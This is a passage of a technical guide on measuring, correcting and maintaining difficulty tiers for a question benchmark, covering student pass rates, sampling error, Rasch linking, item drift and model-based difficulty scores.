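- A table of estimated against measured tiers shows how many labels are right and how many are off by two tiers or more. The share of correct labels should be well above what the developer would get by putting every item in the most common tier.

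A correction that minimizes error pulls weak estimates toward the average. Suppose the measured pass rates average 55% with a standard deviation of 22 points, and the estimates correlate with them at 0.44. After the best linear correction on the percentage scale, the estimates would have a standard deviation of only about 10 points. Hardly any would be above 80% or below 10%, so the basic and extreme tiers would be nearly empty.

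An estimator that ranks items fairly well but often puts them in the wrong tier can still separate them into broad easy and hard groups. It can also help the developer choose which items to give to students first, especially those with estimates close to a cut point and those that might belong in a tier with few items. If the estimator does no better than guessing the average pass rate for every item, the developer shouldn't publish tiers based on it.

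## Measuring pass rates with real students

Students' answers are the only direct evidence of a pass rate. However, the easiest records to get often come from unusual students or unsuitable conditions, and small samples put many questions in the wrong tier.

### Where measured pass rates come from

University exams come closest to a definition like BoostQA's, because the students are studying the subject, work under a time limit and want to do well. But they have also prepared for that particular exam. Dinh and colleagues suspect that some of the computer science exams in *SciEx* contain "template questions", which come back every year and students can learn to solve by heart. Such a question may be easy for one class and hard for equally able students elsewhere.

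Skipped questions also make pass rates hard to interpret. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, the five programming problems that the AI reviewer rated hardest had an average pass rate of 5.5%, but 85.8% of the students never attempted them. Of those who did, roughly 39% passed. On BoostQA's scale, these problems are "extreme" if the pass rate includes all students and "improvement" if it includes only those who tried. The 39% figure is probably too high, because the students who tried were likely the stronger ones. The 5.5% figure partly reflects time pressure, since the harder problems mostly came later in the exam. If a tier is defined by a timed test, a skipped question should count as a failure, but the developer should vary the order of the questions between students.

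Online homework systems have records on far more questions, but students can usually retry until they succeed, so only first attempts are useful for assigning tiers. Even first attempts may include help from a textbook, a friend or a chatbot. Low-stakes quizzes can also be too easy to show which questions are harder. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) describes quizzes given during data science lectures, in which about 70% of the questions had a pass rate of 100%.

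National exams have so many candidates that sampling error hardly matters, but they rarely cover university subjects. Some exam programmes, such as Brazil's ENEM, publish a difficulty parameter instead of a pass rate. To convert the parameter into a pass rate, a developer needs to know how ability is distributed in the reference group.

Contestants choose to enter contests, so they are probably stronger than typical students of the subject. They often also choose which problems to attempt. In *OJBench*, Wang and colleagues based the difficulty of each olympiad problem on votes from people who had solved it, which excluded anyone who found it impossible.

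A developer who recruits a panel can control the test conditions, but has to check whether the panel represents the wider student population. Follette, McCarthy and colleagues (2015), in *The Quantitative Reasoning for College Science (QuaRCS) Assessment, 1*, describe a numeracy test that nearly 2,000 students took in 20 courses, most of them general science courses for students of other subjects. Of 1,480 such students at one university, only 12% planned to major in science, engineering, mathematics or computing, although these fields made up 37% of the university's degrees. This group suited the test's purpose, but its pass rates would make quantitative questions look harder than they are for the university's students as a whole.

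Panel members can also put in too little effort. In *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, Sharpnack and Lo (2026) note that people try less hard on items that don't count towards their score. Testing companies often avoid this by mixing new items into a real exam without marking them as new, and a lecturer could do the same.

### How many students an item needs

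If $n$ students are a random sample of the reference group and the true pass rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About two-thirds of measured rates fall within one standard error of the true rate, and about 95% within two. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

| True pass rate | 20 students | 100 students | 300 students |
|---|---|---|---|
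| 10% | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 8.9 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

An item with a true pass rate of 45% belongs in BoostQA's improvement tier (30% to just under 50%). If 50 students answer it, it gets the right label when 15 to 24 of them pass. The binomial distribution gives a 28.4% chance that 25 or more pass and a 1.0% chance that 14 or fewer do, so the item would be placed in the wrong tier 29.4% of the time.

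With 20 students the error rate is 46%, with 100 it is 18%, and with 300 it is about 5%. Adding students helps much less when an item's true pass rate is very close to a cut point. An item with a true pass rate of 49% would need about 6,800 students to bring the error rate down to 5%.

In one of the Peking University exams in *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, 95 of the 120 students solved one problem, a pass rate of 79.2%. One more pass would have raised the rate to 80% and moved the problem from the standard tier to the basic tier. Nobody solved the hardest problem, but with only 120 students, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

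The formula overstates the precision when students come from a few classes, because classmates share a teacher and may all have missed the same topic. Suppose 10% of the variation in the answers to an item comes from differences between classes. Then 100 students from five classes of 20 give only about as much precision as 34 students drawn independently. It is usually better to test a few students from each of many classes.

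### Why the hardest items look easier on a retest

Sampling error is especially harmful at the ends of the scale. Suppose 100 items all have a true pass rate of 15%, which puts them in the challenge tier, and 20 students answer each one. An item looks extreme if at most one student passes, which happens 17.6% of the time by chance. The developer would therefore wrongly label about 18 items as extreme. If another 20 students answer those 18 items, the average pass rate will be around 15%, and the items will seem to have become easier.

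The same thing happens in other fields when researchers select the most extreme of many estimates. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) describes how the largest effects in big experiments are often much smaller in follow-up studies. A very low measured pass rate is usually due partly to a hard question and partly to bad luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next sample.

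One remedy is to retest the items in the outer tiers and use only the new results. A cheaper one is shrinkage, which pulls each measured rate $\hat p$ towards the average $\bar p$ of all the items:

$$p_{\text{shrunk}} = w\,\hat p + (1-w)\,\bar p, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true pass rates and $s^2$ is the average squared standard error. The developer can estimate $\sigma^2$ by subtracting $s^2$ from the variance of the measured rates.

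Suppose the true rates have an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 22 points. With 20 students per item, $w$ is 0.83, so a measured rate of 5% becomes 13.5% and the item moves from the extreme tier to the challenge tier. The adjustment is equivalent to adding about four imaginary students with a 55% pass rate. With 100 students per item, $w$ is 0.96 and the 5% becomes only 7%.

Shrinkage reduces the typical error across all items but makes some individual estimates worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that it can bias the estimate of something that really is far from the rest. For example, a few very hard items in an otherwise easy benchmark would look easier than they are. The developer can limit this by shrinking towards the average for similar items, such as open-ended questions in the same subject.

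### Linking items that different students answered

No student can answer thousands of questions, so different groups have to answer different questions, and one group may be stronger than another. If both groups also answer some of the same questions, called anchor items, the developer can use these to correct for the difference in ability.

Suppose class A represents the reference group and class B took a new item that class A never saw. Both classes answered three anchor items. For simplicity, every student within a class has the same ability.

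| Item | Class A | Class B | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 70% | 84% | 0.81 |
| Anchor 2 | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| Anchor 3 | 40% | 60% | 0.81 |
| New item | not tested | 45% | |

Class B is about 0.81 logits stronger than class A. Class B's pass rate of 45% on the new item is a logit of −0.20, so the logit for class A should be −0.20 − 0.81 = −1.01, or a pass rate of 27%. That puts the new item in the challenge tier, although class B's result would put it in the improvement tier.

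With 100 students in each class, the new item's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 38% because of sampling error alone. Adding anchors would narrow this range somewhat. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) points out that standard linking works well in large testing programmes because many people take each version of the test. University classes often have far fewer students.

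A Rasch fit extends this calculation to many groups and items. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most likely, treating items a student never saw as missing data. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the developer has to choose a zero point. The developer then converts each difficulty into a pass rate by averaging the Rasch formula over the abilities in the reference group.

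A bad anchor can distort the whole scale. Zeileis (2024), in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, analyzed a first-year mathematics exam that 729 students at the University of Innsbruck took in two sessions. Both sessions had 13 questions on the same topics, but some questions were different. With the first question as the anchor, nearly all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the sessions. With question 10 as the anchor, only three clearly did. Question 10 was the better choice because both groups had to solve three linear equations that differed only in their numbers. The first question was harder in the second session, so using it as the anchor made most of the other questions look easier there.

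Anchors that agree can still be wrong. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding items unusually hard for one group, explains that comparing items with each other can't detect a shift they all share. If class B's lecturer had covered all three anchors the week before, the table would look the same. Class B might then be no stronger than class A, in which case the new item's pass rate in class A would be 45%, not 27%. Developers should therefore choose anchors that neither group has practised, and check for item drift before reusing old ones.

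Another way to link two sets of items is to have the same test-takers answer both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does this with AI models, which can answer every item in a benchmark. The resulting scale measures how hard the items are for AI models, so this method can't replace anchors when sorting items into student tiers.

### What the Rasch model assumes, and how misfit shows

The Rasch model is attractive because a comparison between two items shouldn't depend on which students answered them. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) calls this property specific objectivity. The property holds only if a single ability explains the answers, the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every item, and nobody gains by guessing. Each item must also be equally hard for all students of the same ability, and answering one item mustn't help with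 another.

One way to check the difficulty estimates is to fit the model separately to two groups of students, split for example by university or total score, and plot one set of difficulties against the other. The items should lie close to a straight line. *Assessing Learning in Small Sized Physics Courses* (2015) did this for a 30-item test and found that the two sets agreed within measurement error, with two extreme items furthest from the line. Very easy and very hard items will often lie furthest out, because nearly everyone gets them right or nearly everyone gets them wrong, which makes their difficulty estimates less precise.

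Another check compares each answer with the model's prediction. If a student has probability $P$ of success and $x$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the squared standardized error is

$$\frac{(x-P)^2}{P(1-P)}.$$

An item's "outfit" statistic is the average of its squared standardized residuals and should be close to 1. If a student with a 95% chance of success gets the item wrong, that one answer contributes a value of 19 to the average, so a few careless slips can make a good item look bad. The related "infit" statistic gives less weight to such unexpected answers. When both are high, the item may have a wrong answer key, or may depend on something other than the main ability.

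Implausibly extreme difficulty estimates usually mean that too few students took the test. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) fitted a related model, which also lets the steepness vary between items, to the answers of 45 students on 22 questions. Five questions had to be dropped because every student gave the same response, and the difficulties of the rest ran from −45 to 9. According to Sharpnack and Lo, high-stakes tests often require hundreds of responses per item. Developers with only a few dozen students are better off using simple pass rates and giving every student the same items.

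### What benchmarks have done with student data

*UGMathBench* has some of the largest samples of university students. If a problem had the average first-attempt accuracy of 56.5%, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points with the fewest students (99) and 1.3 points with the most (1,537). The averages don't identify which problems are hard, and Xu and colleagues checked only 100 problems, or 2% of the benchmark. But the grading system also stores a difficulty level for every problem. A developer could compare those levels with first-attempt pass rates to see whether they would work as tiers.

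*SciEx* comes closer to comparing difficulty labels with student results. Lecturers labeled 51 of its questions easy, 71 medium and 32 hard, and students averaged 45.3% of the available points across the exams. Dinh and colleagues chart the drop in student scores from easy to hard questions but don't give figures for the three levels.

The drop is weaker support for lecturers' judgement than it seems. The lecturers entered the difficulty label on the same page as the students' average score, so they may have had the results in mind when they chose it. The averages also include partial credit, so they aren't pass rates.

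Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used public records to place thousands of problems on difficulty scales. For 3,975 problems from American mathematics contests, they started from the percentage of contestants who solved each one. They then fitted a Rasch model with an added chance $c$ of guessing correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

Comparing pass rates from different years requires assuming that the students who enter a given level of contest are equally able every year. If one year's contestants were half a logit weaker, 38% of them would solve a problem that 50% normally solve, and the problem would look harder than it is. Repeating some problems as anchor items could test this assumption, but contests need new problems every year.

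Ding and colleagues also removed the answer options from the multiple-choice problems, so the AI models are tested on a harder version than the students were. The guessing term can account for this in the difficulty scores, but a developer sorting the problems by the published percentages would first have to correct those percentages for guessing.

Ding and colleagues rated 7,663 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces using Glicko-2, a rating system developed for games such as chess. It treats each attempt as a match between the contestant and the problem. A problem's rating rises when a contestant fails, and by more if that contestant is highly rated. This partly corrects for strong contestants choosing the hard problems, though it can't account for people who never tried. For 76,763 chess puzzles, they used the existing ratings from the chess site Lichess, which uses the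 same system.

The final difficulty scores run from 0 to 1 within each dataset and aren't pass rates. Their uncertainty also varies widely. One programming problem has a difficulty of 0.204 ± 0.025, while another has 0.062 ± 0.122, so nobody can be sure which is harder. To turn these ratings into student tiers, a developer would need the ratings of a suitable group of students.

### Measuring a sample of items and correcting the rest

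Testing every item often takes too much student time. A benchmark of 5,000 items with 100 students per item needs 500,000 answers, or 25,000 student-hours at 20 items an hour. A less time-consuming design has a language model estimate every pass rate, then tests students on a random sample of items and uses the results to correct the estimates.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops the basic method, which builds on older work in survey sampling. If $q_i$ is the estimated pass rate of item $i$, $p_i$ is its measured rate, and students answer $m$ of the $M$ items, the corrected average for the benchmark is

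$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} (p_i - q_i).$$

The first term is the average estimate, and the second is the average error in the sample. If the sample is random, the corrected average is unbiased even when the model's estimates are poor.

The errors may differ between easy and hard items, so the developer should sort the items by estimated tier and draw a random sample from each. Suppose a model estimates an average pass rate of 85% for 600 items and 35% for another 400, or 65% overall. If the measured rates in the samples average 15 points below the estimates for the first group and 5 points below for the second, the corrected averages are 70% and 30%, or 54% overall. Fisch and Maynez (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, found that dividing the data this way can give substantially narrower margins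 of error than a single random sample.

The better the estimates, the fewer items the developer needs to test. According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the required sample shrinks by about the squared correlation between estimates and measurements. With a correlation of 0.87, the developer could test about 76% fewer items, but with 0.44 only about 19% fewer. The rule is less reliable with fewer than 20 measured cases, so each estimated tier should have at least 20.

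For a fixed number of answers, testing more items with fewer students each is better. Suppose the model's errors vary by 18 points from item to item and the developer can collect 10,000 answers. Testing 100 items on 100 students each gives an average correction with a standard error of about 1.9 points. With 500 items and 20 students each, the standard error is 0.9 points, because differences between items contribute more to it than sampling error within each item.

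Even when the averages are right, some items can be in the wrong tier. The developer can fit the logit correction to the items students answered and apply it to the rest. The correction should stay simple. Sharpnack and Lo trained a model on 468 measured vocabulary items to predict difficulty, and found that 15 basic features alone worked better on new items than those features combined with a language model's much more detailed representation of the text.

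For items that students answered, the developer can combine the measured rate with the corrected estimate, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller error. Suppose 9 out of 20 students pass an item, a rate of 45% with a standard error of 11 points, and the corrected estimate is 30% with a typical error of 15 points. The weighted average is about 40%, with an error of about 9 points. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, develop a more general method that shrinks many averages towards predictions at once, with the amount of shrinkage estimated from the data.

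If the budget allows a second round of testing, the developer should start with the items that have the most extreme pass rates so far, since those results are the most likely to come from luck or a faulty answer key. The developer should then retest items about 5 to 10 points from a cut point, because one or two hundred more students are usually enough to settle which tier they belong in. Items within a point or two of a cut point would need thousands of students, so it is cheaper to publish their pass rates and accept that some of the labels are wrong.

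## Keeping the tiers stable over time

A pass rate depends on which students answered the item and when. Suppose a developer retests an item after a year and its pass rate has risen from 28% to 61%. The new students may be stronger. The item may also have become easier for students of the same ability, because its answer has leaked or a course now covers its topic. Or someone may have corrected or reworded it, in which case the two pass rates are for different questions.

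If an item's pass rate rises because the students are stronger, the item should keep its label, since the tiers refer to the original reference group. If the item has become easier for equally able students (item drift), it needs a new label or a replacement, and a reworded version counts as a new item.

Raw pass rates can't separate these cases. On one teacher's data structures finals in *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, the average pass rate fell from 65.6% in spring 2024 to 40.8% in fall 2025. The exams were also getting harder. The AI reviewer's average difficulty rating rose every semester, from 2.0 in spring 2024 to 3.4 in spring 2026. Only problems repeated from one exam to the next could show whether the students had changed too.

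### Telling a stronger cohort from item drift

Anchor items can link two years just as they link two classes. Suppose 100 students answer five items in 2025, and 100 students from the next cohort answer the same items in 2026. For simplicity, all students within a year have the same ability.

| Item | 2025 | 2026 | Change in logits | Change minus the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 86% | 0.43 | 0.03 |
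| B | 60% | 69% | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| C | 45% | 55% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| D | 25% | 33% | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| E | 28% | 61% | 1.39 | 0.99 |

Items A to D all became about 0.4 logits easier, as they would if the 2026 students were 0.4 logits stronger. Item E changed by 0.99 logits more than that, so it has probably drifted.

A developer who relied on the raw 2026 figures would move item C from BoostQA's improvement tier to its standard tier, and item D from challenge to improvement, although neither item has drifted. Item E does need to move from challenge to standard. Its 2026 logit is 0.45, and subtracting the cohort's 0.40 leaves 0.05, or a pass rate of 51% for students like those of 2025.

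The median change is safer than the average here because item E pulls the average up to 0.60 logits. Using the average would make the other four items look about 0.2 logits harder than before and cut item E's apparent drift to 0.79 logits. *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* reports that tests following students over several years often violate the assumption that their anchor items stay equally difficult.

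With 100 students a year, sampling error alone typically changes an item's logit by about 0.3. Item E's drift is probably too large to be sampling error, but a drift of 0.3 would be very weak evidence of a real change.

Researchers at two American medical boards flag an item when its difficulty has moved by more than 0.6 logits. O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues report in *How much item drift is too much?* that this usually flags fewer than 15% of their anchor items. The threshold makes sense for an exam with a single overall score, where small drifts in opposite directions largely cancel out, but it is loose for tiers. BoostQA's improvement tier is only 0.85 logits wide, so if its items were evenly spread, a drift of 0.6 logits would push about 70% of them into a neighboring tier.

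A stricter threshold requires more students. With 100 students a year, even the 0.6 threshold would wrongly flag about 5% of stable items with pass rates near 30%, and about 20% of stable items with pass rates near 10%.

### How much items drift, and why

Most items in large testing programmes are fairly stable. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift* (2021) re-estimated the difficulty of items in an American school test, using answers from fall 2017 to spring 2019. The original estimates dated from before May 2013. Between 4.2% and 6.9% of the items were likely to be unstable. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 items would have 42 to 69 suspect labels after several years.

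*Creating a K-12 Adaptive Test* reports an average drift of less than 0.01 standard deviations over periods of 7 to 22 years. This average is weak evidence that tiers are stable, because items that get easier can offset items that get harder. The high correlations between the old and new difficulties are better evidence. For college students, the College Board's *An Investigation of Scale Drift for Arithmetic Assessment of ACCUPLACER* found that a placement test's arithmetic scale stayed reasonably stable from 2004 to 2007.

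These programmes try to keep their items secret, and school arithmetic changes slowly. Items in a public benchmark of university questions will probably drift more.

Changes in teaching can make groups of items easier or harder together. *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift* (Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger, 1988) studied ten years of data from the College Board's physics test. Whether an item became relatively easier or harder depended on its content, and reflected changes in what American schools emphasized. If a physics department stops teaching optics, optics items will get harder for its students. A developer whose anchors are all about optics would wrongly conclude that the students had become weaker at physics overall, so the anchors should cover all the main topics.

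Han and Guo (2011), in *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, point out that a leaked item usually reaches only a small share of test-takers, but that can be enough to change its tier. If 20% of students have seen the answer to an item with a 28% pass rate and all get it right, while the rest do as well as before, the pass rate rises to about 42% and the item moves from challenge to improvement. The item's outfit statistic can help identify a leak because it rises when weak students unexpectedly get a hard item right. When a course starts covering the topic, students of every ability should improve, so outfit should change less.

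### Corrected and reworded items

Correcting an answer key can change an item's pass rate. Suppose 12% of students chose option A, which the key listed as correct, and 55% chose option B, which was correct. Fixing the key moves the item from the challenge tier to the standard tier. A developer who has kept each student's chosen option can rescore the old answers.

A developer who rewords a question can't rescore students' old answers to it, because nobody knows how those students would have answered the new version. The developer should give the new version its own identifier and treat its pass rate as an estimate until students have answered it.

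Checking questions thoroughly before measuring their difficulty prevents some of these problems. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,198 practice questions for two finance qualifications, the CFA and the FRM. Reviewers checked every question twice before the difficulty labels were set. They revised the wording or options of 221 questions and corrected 36 answer keys.

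### Students' use of AI

AI could raise pass rates on unsupervised tests, where students can consult a chatbot, and lower them on supervised ones, because students who let it do their homework may learn less. Evidence on pass rates is still thin, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both effects in a mathematics placement test used at more than 400 American colleges and universities.

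One study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. The graph problems served much the same purpose as anchor items. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones.

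If the graph problems stayed equally hard, a word problem's 35% pass rate would fall to about 29% under supervision, moving the problem down into BoostQA's challenge tier. Without supervision, the pass rate would rise to about 50%, the edge of the standard tier.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers to 66 items, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues had to infer AI use from the pattern of results, and four of the five researchers work for the company that owns the test. Still, a change in the curriculum or the students would not easily explain why the results moved in opposite directions. The researchers also cite an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students, in which access to GPT-4 improved performance during practice by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%.

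Developers should take pass rates from supervised tests and include several question formats among the anchors. If all the anchors were word problems, a decline in pass rates on word problems alone would look like a weaker cohort, and graph problems would seem to have become easier.

Benchmark maintainers have to decide which students the tiers describe. If they choose the students of 2022, the labels should stay the same even if later students know less, but labels for current students have to be updated as those students' pass rates change.

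### Tiers based on AI models' pass rates

When a benchmark's tiers depend on how many AI models answer each question correctly, a question's tier can change whenever the developer adds or removes a model.

CARTE, the benchmark about French regions, sorts questions by how many of 32 models get them right. Of 3,173 questions, 808 were easy, 1,393 were medium, 782 were hard, and 190 had pass rates below 10%. Each question has four possible answers and an "I don't know" option, so random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time. A pass rate below 10% therefore suggests that many models make the same mistake or that the answer key is wrong.

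Human reviewers later threw out 41 of those 190 questions (22%), and Almeida Carneiro and colleagues labeled the other 149 hard. Before any automatic filtering, reviewers had checked 1,092 questions and judged only 7% incorrect. Very low pass rates were therefore a useful sign of faulty questions.

The labels still depend on those particular 32 models, which have between 1 and 30 billion parameters. Suppose 12 of them answer a question correctly. The pass rate is 37.5%, below the 40% cut point, so the question is labeled hard. If the developer adds eight stronger models and all eight answer correctly, the pass rate rises to 50% and the question becomes medium.

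Lin and colleagues keep the tiers stable by freezing the labels. They score each question using 17 models, ten accessed through online services and seven run locally. They average the results within each group and give the two groups equal weight. Questions scoring at least two-thirds are easy, and those scoring one-third or less are hard. When they report a model's results by tier, they recalculate the tiers without that model, so its own mistakes can't help make a question hard.

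Freezing the labels keeps them stable but doesn't show that they are correct. With the same models and answers, weighting all 17 models equally would change 4.2% of the labels, and splitting the models into three equally weighted groups would change 9.2%. The choice of models matters more than the weighting. When Lin and colleagues repeatedly divided the 17 models into two halves, the halves' difficulty rankings had an average correlation of 0.82.

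The frozen tiers are only weakly related to exam stage (Cramér's V = 0.174, on a scale from 0 to 1). Hard questions make up 9.8% of CFA Level I, 25.5% of Level II and 19.9% of Level III. However, 1,065 of the 1,437 hard questions had lost a table, case description or other material needed to answer them, so these figures may not show whether later stages are harder for AI models.

Level II questions are underrepresented among the 372 complete hard questions, while questions from Level III and the second part of the FRM each appear nearly twice as often as in the whole benchmark. Missing material therefore explains at least some of the mismatch with exam stage. Lin and colleagues flag the incomplete questions and report results without them, but leave the frozen labels unchanged.

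A different approach is to count some models' failures more than others'. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, calculate difficulty scores for 35,550 questions from the answers of 30 models. Their method, Empirical Interaction Propagation, gives each question $q$ a difficulty $d_q$ and each model $m$ a competency $a_m$:

$$d_q \propto \sum_{m\ \text{fails}\ q}\frac{a_m}{F(m)}, \qquad a_m \propto \sum_{q\ \text{solved by}\ m}\frac{d_q}{S(q)}.$$

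$F(m)$ is the number of questions the model failed, and $S(q)$ is the number of models that solved the question. The computer updates the competency and difficulty scores in turn until they settle, adding a small constant each time. A strong model's failure adds more to a question's difficulty score because the model has high competency and few failures. On one question that 15 models failed, GPT-4o's failure supplied 33% of the difficulty score, and the seven weakest models' failures together supplied 19%.

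The difficulty rankings barely changed when Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed models at random. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.998 after removing one model and 0.938 after removing 15. However, the remaining 15 models had also contributed to the original ranking, which pushes the correlation up. All 30 models date from 2024, so random removals don't simulate the arrival of much stronger models.

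When the pool contained only large models, every model answered the same 58% of the questions correctly, so the method could not rank those questions by difficulty.

The claim of 90% agreement with human judgments comes from 70 pairs of questions. Twenty people, including two of the researchers, chose the harder question in each pair, and 90% is how often the method matched the majority's choice. With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 81% to 95%. Agreement with individual judges was much lower, between 37% and 74% for the ten whose results are printed. The judges also gave opinions about difficulty rather than taking a test, so their choices don't measure pass rates.

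The comparison with simpler methods is hard to interpret. Counting the models that failed each question gave 62.9% agreement with the majority, while a Rasch model gave 50.0%, no better than chance. When every model answers every question, a Rasch model should rank the questions the same way as a simple count. The gap between them must come from ties or from a poor fit, so EIP's advantage over the Rasch model may be smaller than it looks.

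A developer who uses model-based tiers should choose a pool of models with a wide range of abilities. Sun and colleagues ranked models by their results on a public leaderboard, selected some from each part of the ranking, and added a few more from the top and bottom. With 12 models chosen this way, the difficulty estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time.

Open-weight models have an advantage over students as anchors because a developer can save one and run it again years later with its ability unchanged. Keeping several of these models in every new pool makes it possible to link the old and new difficulty scales. Models available only through an online service are less suitable because the provider can withdraw them.

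### A maintenance procedure

Every label needs a date and a record of its source. For a student tier, the record should include the course, year of study, number of students, test conditions, and both the raw and cohort-adjusted pass rates. For a model tier, it should include the exact model versions, the prompts and the weight given to each model.

The developer should then set aside a private group of anchor items and give them to each new cohort under supervision. The anchors should cover the main topics, formats and levels of difficulty. With 100 students a year, the developer can estimate the change in the cohort to within about 0.15 logits using four anchors, or about 0.07 using 20. The anchors should stay private because, if they were published, students could practise them and AI developers could train on them.

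The rule for moving an item between tiers should be set before new results arrive. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* (Seo, 2017) describes a rule that exam bodies use once several hundred candidates have answered an item. If the item's difficulty changes moderately in the same direction in two successive rounds, they average the two new estimates. If the change is large, they remove the item immediately.

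A benchmark developer with 300 students a year could count a drift of 0.4 to 0.8 logits as moderate and anything above 0.8 as large. An item that drifted moderately would change tiers only if its averaged pass rate fell in a different tier. Item E in the example above drifted by 0.99 logits, so the developer would remove it from the scored set until they had checked for a leak or a change in teaching.

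Old labels should stay available after an item moves to another tier. *Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years* (2005) describes a nursing exam's item bank in which about 6,700 items each had two to eleven successive difficulty estimates. A benchmark can keep a similar history by giving each set of labels a version number. Lin and colleagues plan versioned updates every quarter.

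If developers don't keep the old labels, a change in tiers can be mistaken for a change in a model. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 challenge items correctly, and the developer then moves ten of the 100 to another tier because they have become easier. If the model had answered nine of those ten correctly, its challenge score falls from 40% to 34% (31 out of 90), although the model hasn't changed. Developers should therefore save each model's answer to every item, state the label version with every score, and recalculate old scores whenever the labels change.

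## Testing whether student tiers hold for AI models

Tiers that correctly sort questions by difficulty for students can still be a poor guide to AI models, because models may fail on different questions. A developer who wants to use the tiers to draw conclusions about models therefore has to test the tiers on models too.

### Two tests that can disagree

The tier-average test checks whether a model's accuracy falls from the easiest tier to the hardest. The item-order test ranks the items by student pass rate and again by machine difficulty (based on which AI models get each item right) and measures how well the two rankings agree.

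Tiers can pass the tier-average test even when the two rankings are very different, as in this invented example with twelve items.

| Tier | Students who pass each item | AI models that pass the same items | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% | 60%, 100%, 25%, 95% | 70% |
| standard | 65%, 60%, 55%, 50% | 45%, 85%, 90%, 20% | 60% |
| challenge | 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 70%, 5%, 88%, 37% | 50% |

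The models' average score falls by ten points per tier, but the rank correlation between student and model results across the twelve items is only 0.31. Three-quarters of the models fail one item that 85% of students pass, and 88% of the models solve another that only 15% of students pass.

Averaging hides this kind of disagreement, so large tiers pass the tier-average test easily. Suppose student difficulty and machine difficulty both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.34, and the developer sorts 500 items into fifths by student difficulty. The average machine difficulty of the hardest fifth will be about 0.95 standard deviations above that of the easiest fifth. That gap is roughly seven times its standard error, so the models will almost certainly score lower on the hardest fifth. But in a random pair with one item from each of these fifths, the item that is easier for students will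 be harder for the models 24% of the time. For neighboring fifths in the middle of the range, this happens about 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The tier-average test is enough for a developer who only wants to plot accuracy against student difficulty. A developer who wants to predict which questions a model will miss, or to use ten questions to represent a tier of 200, also needs good results on the item-order test.

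Measurement errors make the correlation look lower than it is. If $R_s$ and $R_m$ are the reliabilities of the student and machine difficulties (the share of the variance in each that is real), then approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_s R_m}.$$

In the earlier shrinkage example, pass rates from 20 students per item had a reliability of 0.83. If the machine difficulties have a reliability $R_m$ of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 will produce an observed correlation of about 0.41. The developer can estimate $R_m$ by splitting the models into two groups and comparing how they rank the items.

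### Evidence that harder tiers are harder for models

A partly trained Llama-3 model's average accuracy on BoostQA fell steadily as the tiers got harder, from 60.74% on the basic tier to 33.78% on the extreme tier.

The model's accuracy fell by 1.1 logits, less than a third of the smallest drop possible for the students. Their average would have to fall by at least 3.6 logits, the distance between the 80% and 10% cut points. Guessing on multiple-choice questions may explain some of the difference, but the model's drop would also be smaller if difficulty for students were only weakly related to difficulty for models.

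The bigger problem is that the difficulty labels came from another language model. BoostQA's probe shows that one model's difficulty estimates can predict another model's accuracy, but not that measured student pass rates would predict it too.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared the performance of several model families with how difficult people found the same items, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Items that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But the larger and more heavily tuned models still made mistakes on easy items, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could simply trust the answers. The tiers would pass the tier-average test here, but a "basic" label would not mean that a model's answer was reliable.

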